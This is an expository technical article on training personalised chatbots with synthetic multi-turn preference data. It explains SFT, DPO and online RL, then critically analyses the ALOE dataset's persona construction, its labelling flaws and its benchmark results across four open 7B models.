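# Training personalised dialogue models on synthetic multi-turn preference data

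## Background: preference pairs, fine-tuning and simulated users

Personalised dialogue training teaches a chat model to suit its replies to the person it is talking to. Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message: "My sourdough came out flat again." Ines is a chemist who bakes at weekends and likes to know why things happen. Tom is a nurse on night shifts with two small children, and he just wants to fix the bread. One possible reply explains how a cool kitchen slows the yeast and how to tell from the dough whether it has risen enough. Another is an instruction to leave the dough somewhere warm for two more hours and then bake it. Both replies give sound advice, but Ines would prefer the first and Tom the second.

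Personalisation here means adapting a reply to the preferences of the particular user rather than those of the average user. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same conversation so far, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The marks depend on the user, so if one user prefers the first of two replies about sourdough and another user, Tom, prefers the second, the same pair is marked in opposite ways for them.

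Ines and Tom, described above, are invented users. A written description of an invented user is called a persona, and it usually includes some facts about the user's life and some personality traits. A language model that is given Tom's persona and told to write what he would write is a simulated user. Researchers can produce thousands of preference pairs without asking real people by having one model write the user's messages and others write the replies. The chat model trained on those pairs usually doesn't see the persona, so it has to infer what sort of reply Tom would like from his clipped sentences or a passing mention of a night shift. Whatever it infers about him is its profile of him.

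### The average user

Most preference training pools the choices of many people into a single score, as if there were only one user with the population's average tastes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem this causes. Suppose a subjective question has two possible replies, and 51% of users prefer the first while 49% prefer the second. A model that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's reply, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each reply in proportion to its support, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

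They also describe this as a game in which a player guesses which reply a user prefers. Let $z$ be the probability that a given user prefers the first reply. A player who must guess before learning who the user is can be right with probability at most $\max(\mathbb{E}z,\,1-\mathbb{E}z)$. A player who guesses afterwards can reach $\mathbb{E}\max(z,\,1-z)$, which is never smaller. If everyone in the 51/49 case is certain of their own taste, the two values are 0.51 and 1. If everyone agrees, the values are equal and knowing the user doesn't help. A model that ignores identity is then the better choice, because it needs fewer examples.

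Pooling also affects how replies are ranked. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the learning system as input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. The ranking therefore doesn't account for how much a reply matters to the people who want it.

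The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from well-off families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. To use invented numbers, if 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain twenty units, the average benefit of including it is +3.2 units. The reply that includes it still loses four out of five comparisons, so it ranks lower.

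The obvious remedy is to separate the comparisons by person, for which Barreto and colleagues need only an anonymous rater number on each one. Getting the data is harder. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* that realistic records of personalised multi-turn conversations are missing because privacy and consent make them hard to collect and release. The feedback real users give is noisy and incomplete.

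Human comparisons are also expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a regularly updated textbook, treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. It adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Long conversations add to the difficulty because someone has to be available to write the next message. Collecting multi-turn data is hardly practical if the people who compare the replies aren't the ones who write the messages.

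Even willing users provide little preference data. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) identifies two difficulties: each user provides only a few comparisons, and each comparison is uncertain evidence of what the user wants. For example, a user who picks the shorter of two replies may prefer short replies, or may have noticed that the longer one got a temperature wrong.

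Barreto and colleagues give a theoretical reason to collect preferences from many people, not just to collect many comparisons. They derived a bound on how far a model's measured error can differ from its true error. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never shrinks to zero, however many comparisons each rater supplies. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is tightest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater. This favours synthetic data, because adding a persona costs almost nothing compared with recruiting another volunteer. The argument holds only if the simulated users differ from one another in the ways that real people do.

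### Imitating the chosen reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a conversation together with a chosen reply and adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of that reply becomes more probable, given everything before it. The quantity to minimise is

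$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the reply's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.693 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.105. The user's messages and the earlier turns serve as context and add nothing.

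In synthetic personalisation, the chosen replies usually come from a stronger teacher model that wrote them with help from the persona. The student learns to produce similar text without that help. SFT shows the student only the chosen reply, so it can learn from the two-line answer to Tom what to write, but not that the chemistry lesson was the wrong thing to send him. Lambert describes the usual division between the stages, in which SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, and preference training deals with style and with tastes that are hard to state.

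### From comparisons to a loss

Preference training needs a link between a comparison and a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$. Each $r$ is a reward, a hidden score for how good that reply is. We write $r_A$ for $r(x,A)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far. The logistic function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when they are equal and 73% when $A$'s reward is higher by 1.

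Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to a large set of comparisons and then looks for a chat model that scores well on it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the replies the model writes. The second penalises the model for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The distance between them is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own replies and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without it the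 chat model can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a reply is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the reward shift the model further from the reference model. If two replies' rewards differ by 0.9, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward reply over the other by $e$, about 2.7, when $\beta=0.9$, and by roughly 8,100 when $\beta=0.1$.

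Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice, since it sums over every possible reply. But it depends only on the conversation, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

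$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \quad (i=w,\,l).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and training averages the loss over all stored pairs. The fraction is the reply's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. Its logarithm $\Delta$ (the log-ratio) is positive if the reply has become more probable since training began. The chat model's own probabilities take the place of a separate reward model.

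*Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the ALOE benchmark, sets $\beta$ to 0.9. At the first training step the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2=0.693$. Suppose the log-ratio of the preferred reply then rises by 0.5, which makes that reply about 1.65 times as probable as before, and the log-ratio of the rejected reply falls by 0.5. The difference is now 1, so the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.9 and the loss is $-\log 0.711=0.341$. DPO weights each pair's gradient by how wrong the model's current ordering is, and that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.289, so the pair changes the model less.

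The result would also be 0.341 if the preferred reply's log-ratio had *fallen* by 0.5 and the rejected reply's by 1.5, because the formula uses only the gap between them. According to Lambert, both replies often become less probable in practice, with the rejected one falling further, and the lost probability may go to text that is not in the data. It is unclear how much harm this does.

The DPO loss contains no variable for the user. If $x$ consists of the sourdough message alone, Ines's pair widens the gap and Tom's identical pair, with the labels reversed, narrows it by the same amount. The best compromise is a gap of zero, which leaves the average loss at 0.693. With a 51/49 split, the best value inside $\sigma$ is 0.04, which is barely a preference. Training can separate the two users only if the conversation contains something that distinguishes them, such as Tom's night shift. Multi-turn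 data is therefore useful because earlier turns reveal the hidden context, as well as because real conversations are long.

### Stored replies and fresh ones

DPO in its standard form is offline training: the pairs exist before training starts and stay the same throughout. Online reinforcement learning (online RL) works on replies that the model writes as it goes along. The usual method in RLHF has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The model writes a reply, a reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. A second network estimates the score one should have expected. The difference between the actual and the expected outcome, the advantage $\hat A_t$, says whether a token did better or worse than usual, and the update makes the better ones more probable. In the form that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization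 for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, say, a good token earns no further credit once its probability has gone up by 20%. This keeps one lucky reply from dragging the model a long way. Then the model writes new replies and the cycle starts over.

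We call DPO on stored pairs offline preference training because it samples no new replies and receives no reward during training. We use "online RL" only for training in which the model writes its own replies, receives rewards for them and is updated as a result. Many papers, including Wu and colleagues', call DPO reinforcement learning, which is understandable because its loss is derived from the RLHF objective. But Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, call it "RL-free", and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning.

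More than tidiness hangs on this. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and varied how often fresh replies from the current model replaced old ones. They also tried GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several replies to the same prompt against their group average and so needs no second network. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model (a language model that scores replies or picks the better of two) compares each reply with a fixed competitor's, the win rates were:

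| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% |
| DPO, replies written once in advance | 53.2% |
| DPO, replies from a model refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| DPO, replies always from the current model | 83.1% |
| GRPO, replies always from the current model | 75.2% |

Fresh replies made far more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Lambert, summing up several other comparisons, puts DPO only "a hair behind" the RL methods, so the size of the gap probably depends a good deal on the set-up. The reward in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment reflected general taste, so the results are evidence about training regimes but don't directly show how to suit a reply to Tom.

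All of those runs answered only opening messages. In a conversation, the user's replies also have to be refreshed. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, separates static settings, where the transcript is fixed, from interactive ones, where the next message depends on the model's last reply. If a chatbot asks Tom how much time he has, a live simulated user can answer for him, but a stored transcript can supply his answer only if someone has already asked him. A model that trains on stored conversations can copy good questions from them, but it cannot learn what its own questions would have revealed.

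### Where the labels come from

Both offline and online training require a judgement about which reply is better, and AI systems have taken over part of that work. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model compared replies for harmlessness using a short list of written principles. The general approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The dataset UltraFeedback applied it to general quality in 2023, and according to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO now consist of such machine preferences. Personalised training replaces the single standard behind those labels with a persona, and it gets its labels in three ways.

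A constructed label marks one reply as preferred because of how it was generated, without anyone comparing the two replies. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model answers once with that condition in the prompt and once without it, and the first poem is labelled as preferred. Wu and colleagues use a similar method with personas, giving information about the user only to the writer of the preferred reply. This saves the work of judging each pair, but it assumes that knowing about the user always improves the reply. That is often reasonable, but if a user asks about bread and the reply needlessly mentions his children, the data still records it as the reply he would prefer.

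A judged label comes from a judge model, which reads a persona and both replies and picks the reply that better suits the persona. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) used GPT-4 as the judge for 50 personas, with 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs each. The personas were mostly people famous enough for a language model to make an informed guess at their preferences. This method assumes that the judge can predict what a person would prefer, which is a safer assumption for a celebrity than for someone nobody has written about. According to Lambert, judge models also favour long answers and text that resembles their own output.

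An outcome label is based on what the user does next, so no judge has to guess the user's preferences. Ma and colleagues mark a turn as a failure if the user follows up with another request or a correction, and as a success if the conversation ends there. This assumes that users who stop are satisfied and users who continue are not. The label is therefore wrong when Ines asks another question because the explanation interested her, or when Tom stops because he has given up.

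## ALOE: making conversations and labels from invented personas

Wu and colleagues wanted chat models to pick up a user's tastes during a conversation. For training, they had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, write thousands of conversations with a well-suited and a less well-suited reply at every turn. They released the paper in October 2024 and published it at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. ALOE is strictly the name of their benchmark of 100 test cases, but later papers use it for the training data too. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* reported results on it.

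### The persona pool

An ALOE persona combines a profile and a personality. The profile contains facts such as a job, hobbies or education, and the term doesn't refer here to what a model infers about the user. The personality consists of traits such as being extroverted or judgmental. Wu and colleagues built a separate pool for each because they reasoned that facts mostly determine what people talk about, while personality determines how they talk.

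Both pools grew in the same way from 20 handwritten descriptions. In each round the program drew five descriptions at random, showed them to GPT-4o as examples and asked for 20 new ones. An embedding model then turned every description into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and the program compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

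The value is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the descriptions have little in common. The program discarded any new description that scored above 0.6 against one already in the pool. The rounds continued until almost no new descriptions passed this filter, which left 330 profiles and 71 personalities.

The 330 profiles and 71 personalities could form 23,430 different personas. Wu and colleagues paired them at random and kept 3,310, about one in seven. These personas are less varied than their number suggests. Each profile occurs in about ten of them and each personality in about 47, because the filter compared profiles and personalities separately and never compared whole personas. Barreto and colleagues' bound favours raters who are new draws from the population, and 3,310 users who share 71 personalities fall some way short of that.

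### One turn

Each turn involves four models. Suppose the random draw has produced Tom: a nurse on night shifts with two small children, practical and impatient. So far he has written only that his sourdough came out flat again, and a first reply has told him to try a warmer spot. The second turn runs like this:

1. The simulated user, which has Tom's full persona, writes the next message: "Tried that, no luck. Just in from a night shift and the kids are up in an hour. What now?"
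2. An induction model reads the conversation and the full persona, and picks out the parts of the persona that Tom has revealed. It lists night work, children and an impatient manner. It leaves out nursing, which he hasn't mentioned.
3. A third model receives this list as a hint, together with Tom's message, and writes a reply to suit him: "Probably the starter. Feed it before bed and mix the dough once it has doubled." The data records this reply as preferred.
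4. A fourth model receives the message without the hint and writes what anyone might get, say eight causes of flat bread with a paragraph on each. The data records this one as rejected.
5. The program picks one of the two replies at random, and the simulated user answers it.

The paper describes four distinct models but names only GPT-4o for this work, so they are presumably one model with four sets of instructions. Wu and colleagues produced more than 3,000 conversations of up to ten turns each, or roughly 30,000 preference pairs if most ran to full length. The data for each turn includes the user's message, both replies and which reply continued the conversation. According to *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025), which reuses the data, each turn also includes the list of what the user has revealed.

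Wu and colleagues call these conversations tree-structured because each user message leads to two replies, but the conversation continues from only one of them. An ALOE conversation contains ten user messages by the tenth turn, while a tree that continued from both replies would contain 1,023. The data doesn't include how Tom would have answered the other reply, so nobody can use it to check which of the two would have led to the better conversation.

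### Why the hint covers only what the user has revealed

Wu and colleagues give no reason for restricting the hint, but a good one is that the student's only input will be the conversation. If the preferred reply in Tom's second turn had sympathised with him about a long night on the ward, training would make "ward" more probable after a message that mentions only a night shift. The student would then learn to make confident claims about users that their messages don't support.

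Context distillation trains a student without the extra text that its teacher had. The student can learn the behaviour properly only if it can recover that text from what it does see. It can, in principle, recover a hint made up of revealed facts.

In practice the restriction probably lets some unrevealed details through, because the induction model is given the whole persona. If the persona includes Tom's job as a nurse, the model could easily treat "night shift" as having revealed it, although a warehouse worker could have written the same message. "Nurse" then goes into the hint, and the student learns to make the guess that the restriction should have prevented. An induction model given only the conversation would avoid this, but it would sometimes infer things that aren't in the persona. The hint also leaves out any detail that the simulated user improvises, such as a broken oven, because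 the induction model picks from a fixed list.

Another gap in the hint is that it covers what Tom has revealed but not what would be worth asking him. If Tom asks for a restaurant and has an allergy he hasn't mentioned, the best reply may be a question, but nothing in the procedure favours asking one. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* presents a test for this gap, called ALOE-Unseen. It uses preferences that appear in the full persona but can't be inferred from the conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote user questions that depend on these preferences, and the test checks whether a model identifies the missing information and asks for it.

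### Why chance decides how the conversation continues

If the preferred reply always continued the conversation, every history in the data would contain only well-suited replies. A student could then do well by copying the tone of the earlier assistant turns while making little use of Tom's messages. It would also be unprepared for real use, where the history contains its own replies, some of them poor.

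Because each pick is random, most of the longer histories contain both preferred and rejected replies. By the tenth turn, the chance that all nine earlier picks were the preferred reply is 1 in 512. If the long list of causes is picked in the second turn, Tom might answer "Too much. Which one first?" The student's training data then includes a conversation that has gone badly and a reply that puts it right. Tom's complaint is also useful, because people often reveal what they want when they don't get it.

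But GPT-4o also wrote the poor replies. They are competent, generic answers from a strong model, and a student model with seven or eight billion parameters will make mistakes that none of the stored histories contain.

### What "preferred" means

ALOE constructs its labels, so "preferred" only means "written with the hint". Tom would usually choose that reply, but suppose that in the sixth turn he asks how many grams are in a cup of rye flour. The model without the hint answers, "About 100." The model with it writes, "After a long night shift with little ones to look after, you deserve an easy bake! A cup is about 100 grams, but a no-knead loaf might suit a busy dad better." This reply brings up his children for no reason, assumes that a father of two wants the easy recipe, and buries the number he asked for. Even so, training on the pair makes the plain answer less probable relative to the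 chatty one.

One preference label in the paper's illustration is doubtful. A painter remarks on the lovely weather and asks where to go with a teenage daughter. The preferred reply suggests a virtual reality art exhibition and the rejected one suggests the beach, but many painters would choose the beach on a sunny afternoon. The illustration also includes a preferred reply to the painter's greeting, in which the chatbot is enthusiastic about the sunshine and says it "can't wait to go out".

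Tests of systems resembling deployed ones suggest that such replies are common when a model has access to personal facts. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six chat models with and without memory systems, which store facts about a user and insert them into the prompt. Its 1,700 test questions check for needless personal references, flattery and replies that keep returning to the same facts. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without memory. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving out personal details, but with a memory system it scored between 38 and 78. The models also gave the inserted memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after correction for length.

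Those figures aren't an error rate for ALOE, because Hu and colleagues chose questions that would expose the fault, and a memory system may insert far more text than ALOE's short list. But they compared replies written with and without personal facts, which is also the difference between the two replies in an ALOE pair, and on their questions the reply written with those facts was typically worse.

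The damage from wrong labels depends on where they fall. If one label in ten were wrong at random among otherwise similar pairs, the best value inside DPO's $\sigma$ would be $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$. The model would favour the better reply slightly less strongly, but would still rank the pair correctly. Errors like the one about rye flour instead cluster around short factual questions, which a model can recognise. If the intrusive reply is labelled "preferred" in most pairs of that kind, the model learns to answer such questions intrusively, however good the rest of the data is.

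### An earlier version of the same idea

Researchers had constructed labels for general qualities before anyone did so for personal taste. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made two versions of each prompt, for example one asking for a harmless reply and one for a harmful reply. They marked the reply to the first version as preferred without scoring either reply. They argue, sensibly, that two replies to the same prompt are often so alike that a judge model's choice between them is mostly noise, while opposed prompts produce clearly different replies.

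They also set a condition: apart from the quality in question, the two prompts should be as similar as possible, ideally differing in a single word. Any other difference affects the replies and therefore the label. ALOE doesn't meet this condition. Its prompt for the preferred reply contains the hint but also asks for a concise answer, whatever the persona. This contradicts the persona of Ines, who likes long explanations. According to the paper, the writer of the rejected reply gets "only the user's message". If that means the latest message without the earlier ones, some rejected replies are worse simply because their writer hadn't seen the rest of the conversation. A student can learn useful habits from such pairs, namely being brief and staying on topic, without learning anything about individual users.

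Yang and colleagues also tested relabelling the finished pairs with a judge model. They trained a model on each set of labels and had GPT-4 compare the results. The table shows how often the model trained on the constructed labels won.

| Task | Replies and labels from LLaMA-7B | Replies and labels from LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

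The small model was much better at writing two contrasting replies than at judging which was better. The larger model could do both, and its judgements were clearly the better labels on story outlines. GPT-4o is far more capable than either, so the main reason for skipping the comparison probably no longer applied when Wu and colleagues built their data. A judge given Tom's persona and both replies about rye flour would have had a fair chance of catching the mistake, although judged labels have their own faults.

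Wu and colleagues give indirect evidence for their labels. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four models on the preferred replies and another on the rejected ones, and the copies trained on the preferred replies scored roughly a tenth higher on their benchmark. So the preferred replies are better on average, at least as scored by GPT-4o, but many individual labels could still be wrong. Human annotators checked the test personas and a sample of the benchmark scores, but the paper reports no such check on the training pairs.

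### Random pairs of facts and traits

Flaws in the personas also affect the labels. ALOE pairs profiles and personalities at random, so a nursery teacher is as likely to be cold and judgmental as a prosecutor is. This has some merit, because the student model can't predict a user's manner from their job and has to rely on their messages. Real people also often combine traits that don't usually go together. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found in American survey data that 44.5% of people who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

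Language models are bad at playing personas with unlikely combinations of traits. Liu and colleagues asked seven models to write statements from a given persona's point of view, and counted how many supported the opinion the persona was meant to have. On political topics, the share was 92.5% when the opinion was typical of the persona's group and 75.9% when it was not. The models often reverted to the stereotype even though the prompt stated the opposite. These models were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, but the problem persists. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) still treats unlikely combinations as a challenge, and *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports outright refusals to write as a persona whose traits seemed contradictory.

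In ALOE, this could produce conversations that don't match the persona. Suppose the simulated nursery teacher has a cold persona but writes warm messages because nursery teachers usually do. If the induction model takes "cold" from the persona and passes it on, the preferred reply will be curt, and the student model will learn to answer warm messages curtly.

Random pairing also removes real connections, such as those between age, health and the kind of help people want. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025), which builds simulated users for a health coaching system, takes the statistics for its personas from demographic health studies because language models tend to miss how a person's characteristics go together. ALOE's 3,310 personas are not based on data about a real population, so it is hard to say which real users they resemble.

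### One model's idea of a personality

GPT-4o wrote every ALOE persona except the handwritten seeds. The similarity filter can remove a description that is too close to an earlier one, but it can't add a kind of person that GPT-4o never generates. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took basic facts such as age, sex, race and state from American census data and had six open models fill in varying amounts of the rest for about a million personas. The more of a persona the model had written, the more cheerful the description became and the further the persona's simulated opinions moved from those of the real population. The personas came to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and with the most freely written personas, one simulation of the 2024 presidential election had the Democrats winning every state.

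None of the six models was GPT-4o, and a user's taste in films matters little for advice on baking sourdough. But a pool of personas that leans towards pleasant, articulate people will have too few users who are hard to serve, such as those who are bored, suspicious or bad at explaining what they want.

Models also treat a persona as more predictive of a real person than it is. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the real participants' answers. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. On the same scale, they explained 2.4 times as much of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. If replies written to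 fit a hint have the same tendency, the preferred reply suits Tom only to the extent that he is a typical night worker with children.

The largest omission in ALOE's design may be that its personas have no separate entry for how a person likes to be answered. One personality description governs both how the simulated user writes and how the preferred reply should sound, so a lively user who writes with emojis gets a lively reply with emojis. Many people don't want replies in their own style. Tom writes in clipped sentences because he is tired, and on a day off he might enjoy the chemistry lesson. Someone who chatters happily may still want a two-line answer. Training on ALOE's personas gives a student model little evidence that the way people write can differ from the way they like to be answered.

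## ALOE: what supervised fine-tuning and preference training each added

Wu and colleagues trained four open models on these conversations: Qwen2-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3-8B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, and OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. All four are small models from 2024, and training started from their instruction-tuned versions. They trained each model with SFT and then DPO, and tested it after each stage. The copies they trained on the rejected replies to check the labels also help separate personalisation from a general improvement in style.

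### The recipe

In the SFT stage, Wu and colleagues used the preferred reply as the target at every turn, even where the stored conversation had continued from the rejected one. They also mixed in CodeActInstruct, a dataset without personas in which a model works through tasks over several turns by writing code and reading the result. They added it to preserve the models' general problem-solving and multi-turn skills. They trained the models on the whole mixture for three epochs.

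DPO then trained the fine-tuned model further, with $\beta$ at 0.9 and one pass over the preference pairs. Both stages used batches of 48 examples and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. If one example is a whole conversation, as the paper's notation suggests, one pass over the 3,000-odd conversations is only 60 to 70 updates.

### How the benchmark scores a model

The benchmark has 100 personas, created by the same two-pool procedure as the training personas. Human annotators checked that the personas differed from one another and from those in the training data. GPT-4o plays each persona in a ten-turn conversation with the model under test. After each reply, GPT-4o also uses the full persona, the user's latest message and the reply to score, from 1 to 5, how well the reply suits that user's likely preferences.

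The Alignment Level at turn $k$ is the average of these scores over the personas:

$$\mathrm{AL}(k)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}s_{j,k},$$

where $s_{j,k}$ is the score for persona $j$ at turn $k$. To measure whether replies get better as the conversation goes on, Wu and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten values:

$$\min_{a,b}\;\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(bk+a-\mathrm{AL}(k)\big)^2.$$

The slope $b$ is the improvement rate. A slope of 0.1 means the score rises by about a tenth of a point per turn. The reported $R^2$ is the share of the variation between turns that the fitted line accounts for.

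The judge doesn't see the earlier conversation, so Alignment Level measures how well a reply fits the persona, which is related to how much the model has learned about the user but isn't the same thing. Suppose Tom has already said that a warmer spot didn't help, and two turns later the model suggests a warmer spot again. The judge can't tell that the advice is a repeat. If the model guesses that Tom does hospital work and mentions it, the reply looks well suited to the nurse in the persona, even if Tom has never mentioned his job.

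The judge's rubric also rewards replies that are "human-like, engaging, and concise", whoever the user is. GPT-4o wrote the training replies, played the users and gave the scores, so a trained model may score higher merely by sounding like GPT-4o.

### The gain from each stage

The table shows Alignment Levels averaged over all ten turns. The last column gives the share of each model's total gain that came from SFT on the preferred replies.

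| Model | Before training | SFT on rejected replies | SFT on preferred replies | SFT on preferred replies, then DPO | SFT's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.57 | 4.76 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.42 | 3.80 | 4.16 | 4.18 | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 49% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.89 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 4.65 | 45% |

The gain from preference training varied across the four models, even though they were similar in size and trained with the same data and settings. SFT produced nearly all of Llama-3's improvement but less than half of OLMo's, where DPO added almost a full point.

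Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 32.0% from the two stages together, and 10.0% from DPO on top of SFT. OLMo raises both averages considerably. The other three models average 22% for both stages together and under 5% for DPO.

The smallest differences are probably noise. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of about one point, an average over 100 personas has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over all ten turns is somewhat more precise, but not by much if replies in the same conversation tend to get similar scores. Llama-3's gain of 0.02 after DPO is far too small to count as an effect, but the gains for Mistral and OLMo are large enough to take seriously.

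Some figures in the paper's prose don't match its table. Wu and colleagues write that untrained Qwen2 averaged 4.67 and that the other three models were below 3. The table gives Qwen2's average as 3.81, which is correct for the ten scores listed, and only OLMo was below 3. Wu and colleagues also write that DPO raised every model's improvement rate, but OLMo's fell.

### Did the replies get better as the conversation went on?

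A good average can come from a pleasant manner that suits most people from the first reply. A score that rises over the conversation is better evidence that the model is learning about the user. The improvement rates were:

| Model | Before training | SFT on rejected replies | SFT on preferred replies | SFT on preferred replies, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.093 |
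| Llama-3-8B | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.084 |

Mistral's results are the strongest evidence for the method. Before training, its scores hardly rose over the conversation, and a straight line fitted to them explained only 7% of the variation between turns. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they rose from 3.85 to 4.60 over the conversation, and the line explained 93%. DPO improved the first reply by 0.21 points and each of the last four by about half a point or more. A model that had learned to use what the user says would produce this pattern.

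Llama-3 showed nearly the opposite pattern. SFT raised its scores by between 0.62 and 0.83 points at every turn and left the curve as flat as before, which is what a general change of manner would produce. After DPO, the tenth reply scored 0.23 points higher than the first, mostly because the first reply had become slightly worse.

Qwen2 had the steepest slope in the table before any training on ALOE's data, rising from 2.87 in the first turn to 4.70 in the tenth. SFT raised its first-turn score by 1.25 points but its tenth-turn score by only 0.13, so training mostly improved the early replies. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) reports a very similar curve for an untrained Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.6 as the judge. That model scored 2.93 in the first turn, 4.70 in the tenth and 3.78 on average, so Qwen2's curve is unlikely to be an accident. A model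 with no training in personalisation can probably pick up a user's tone and interests simply because its input contains more of the user's messages as the conversation goes on.

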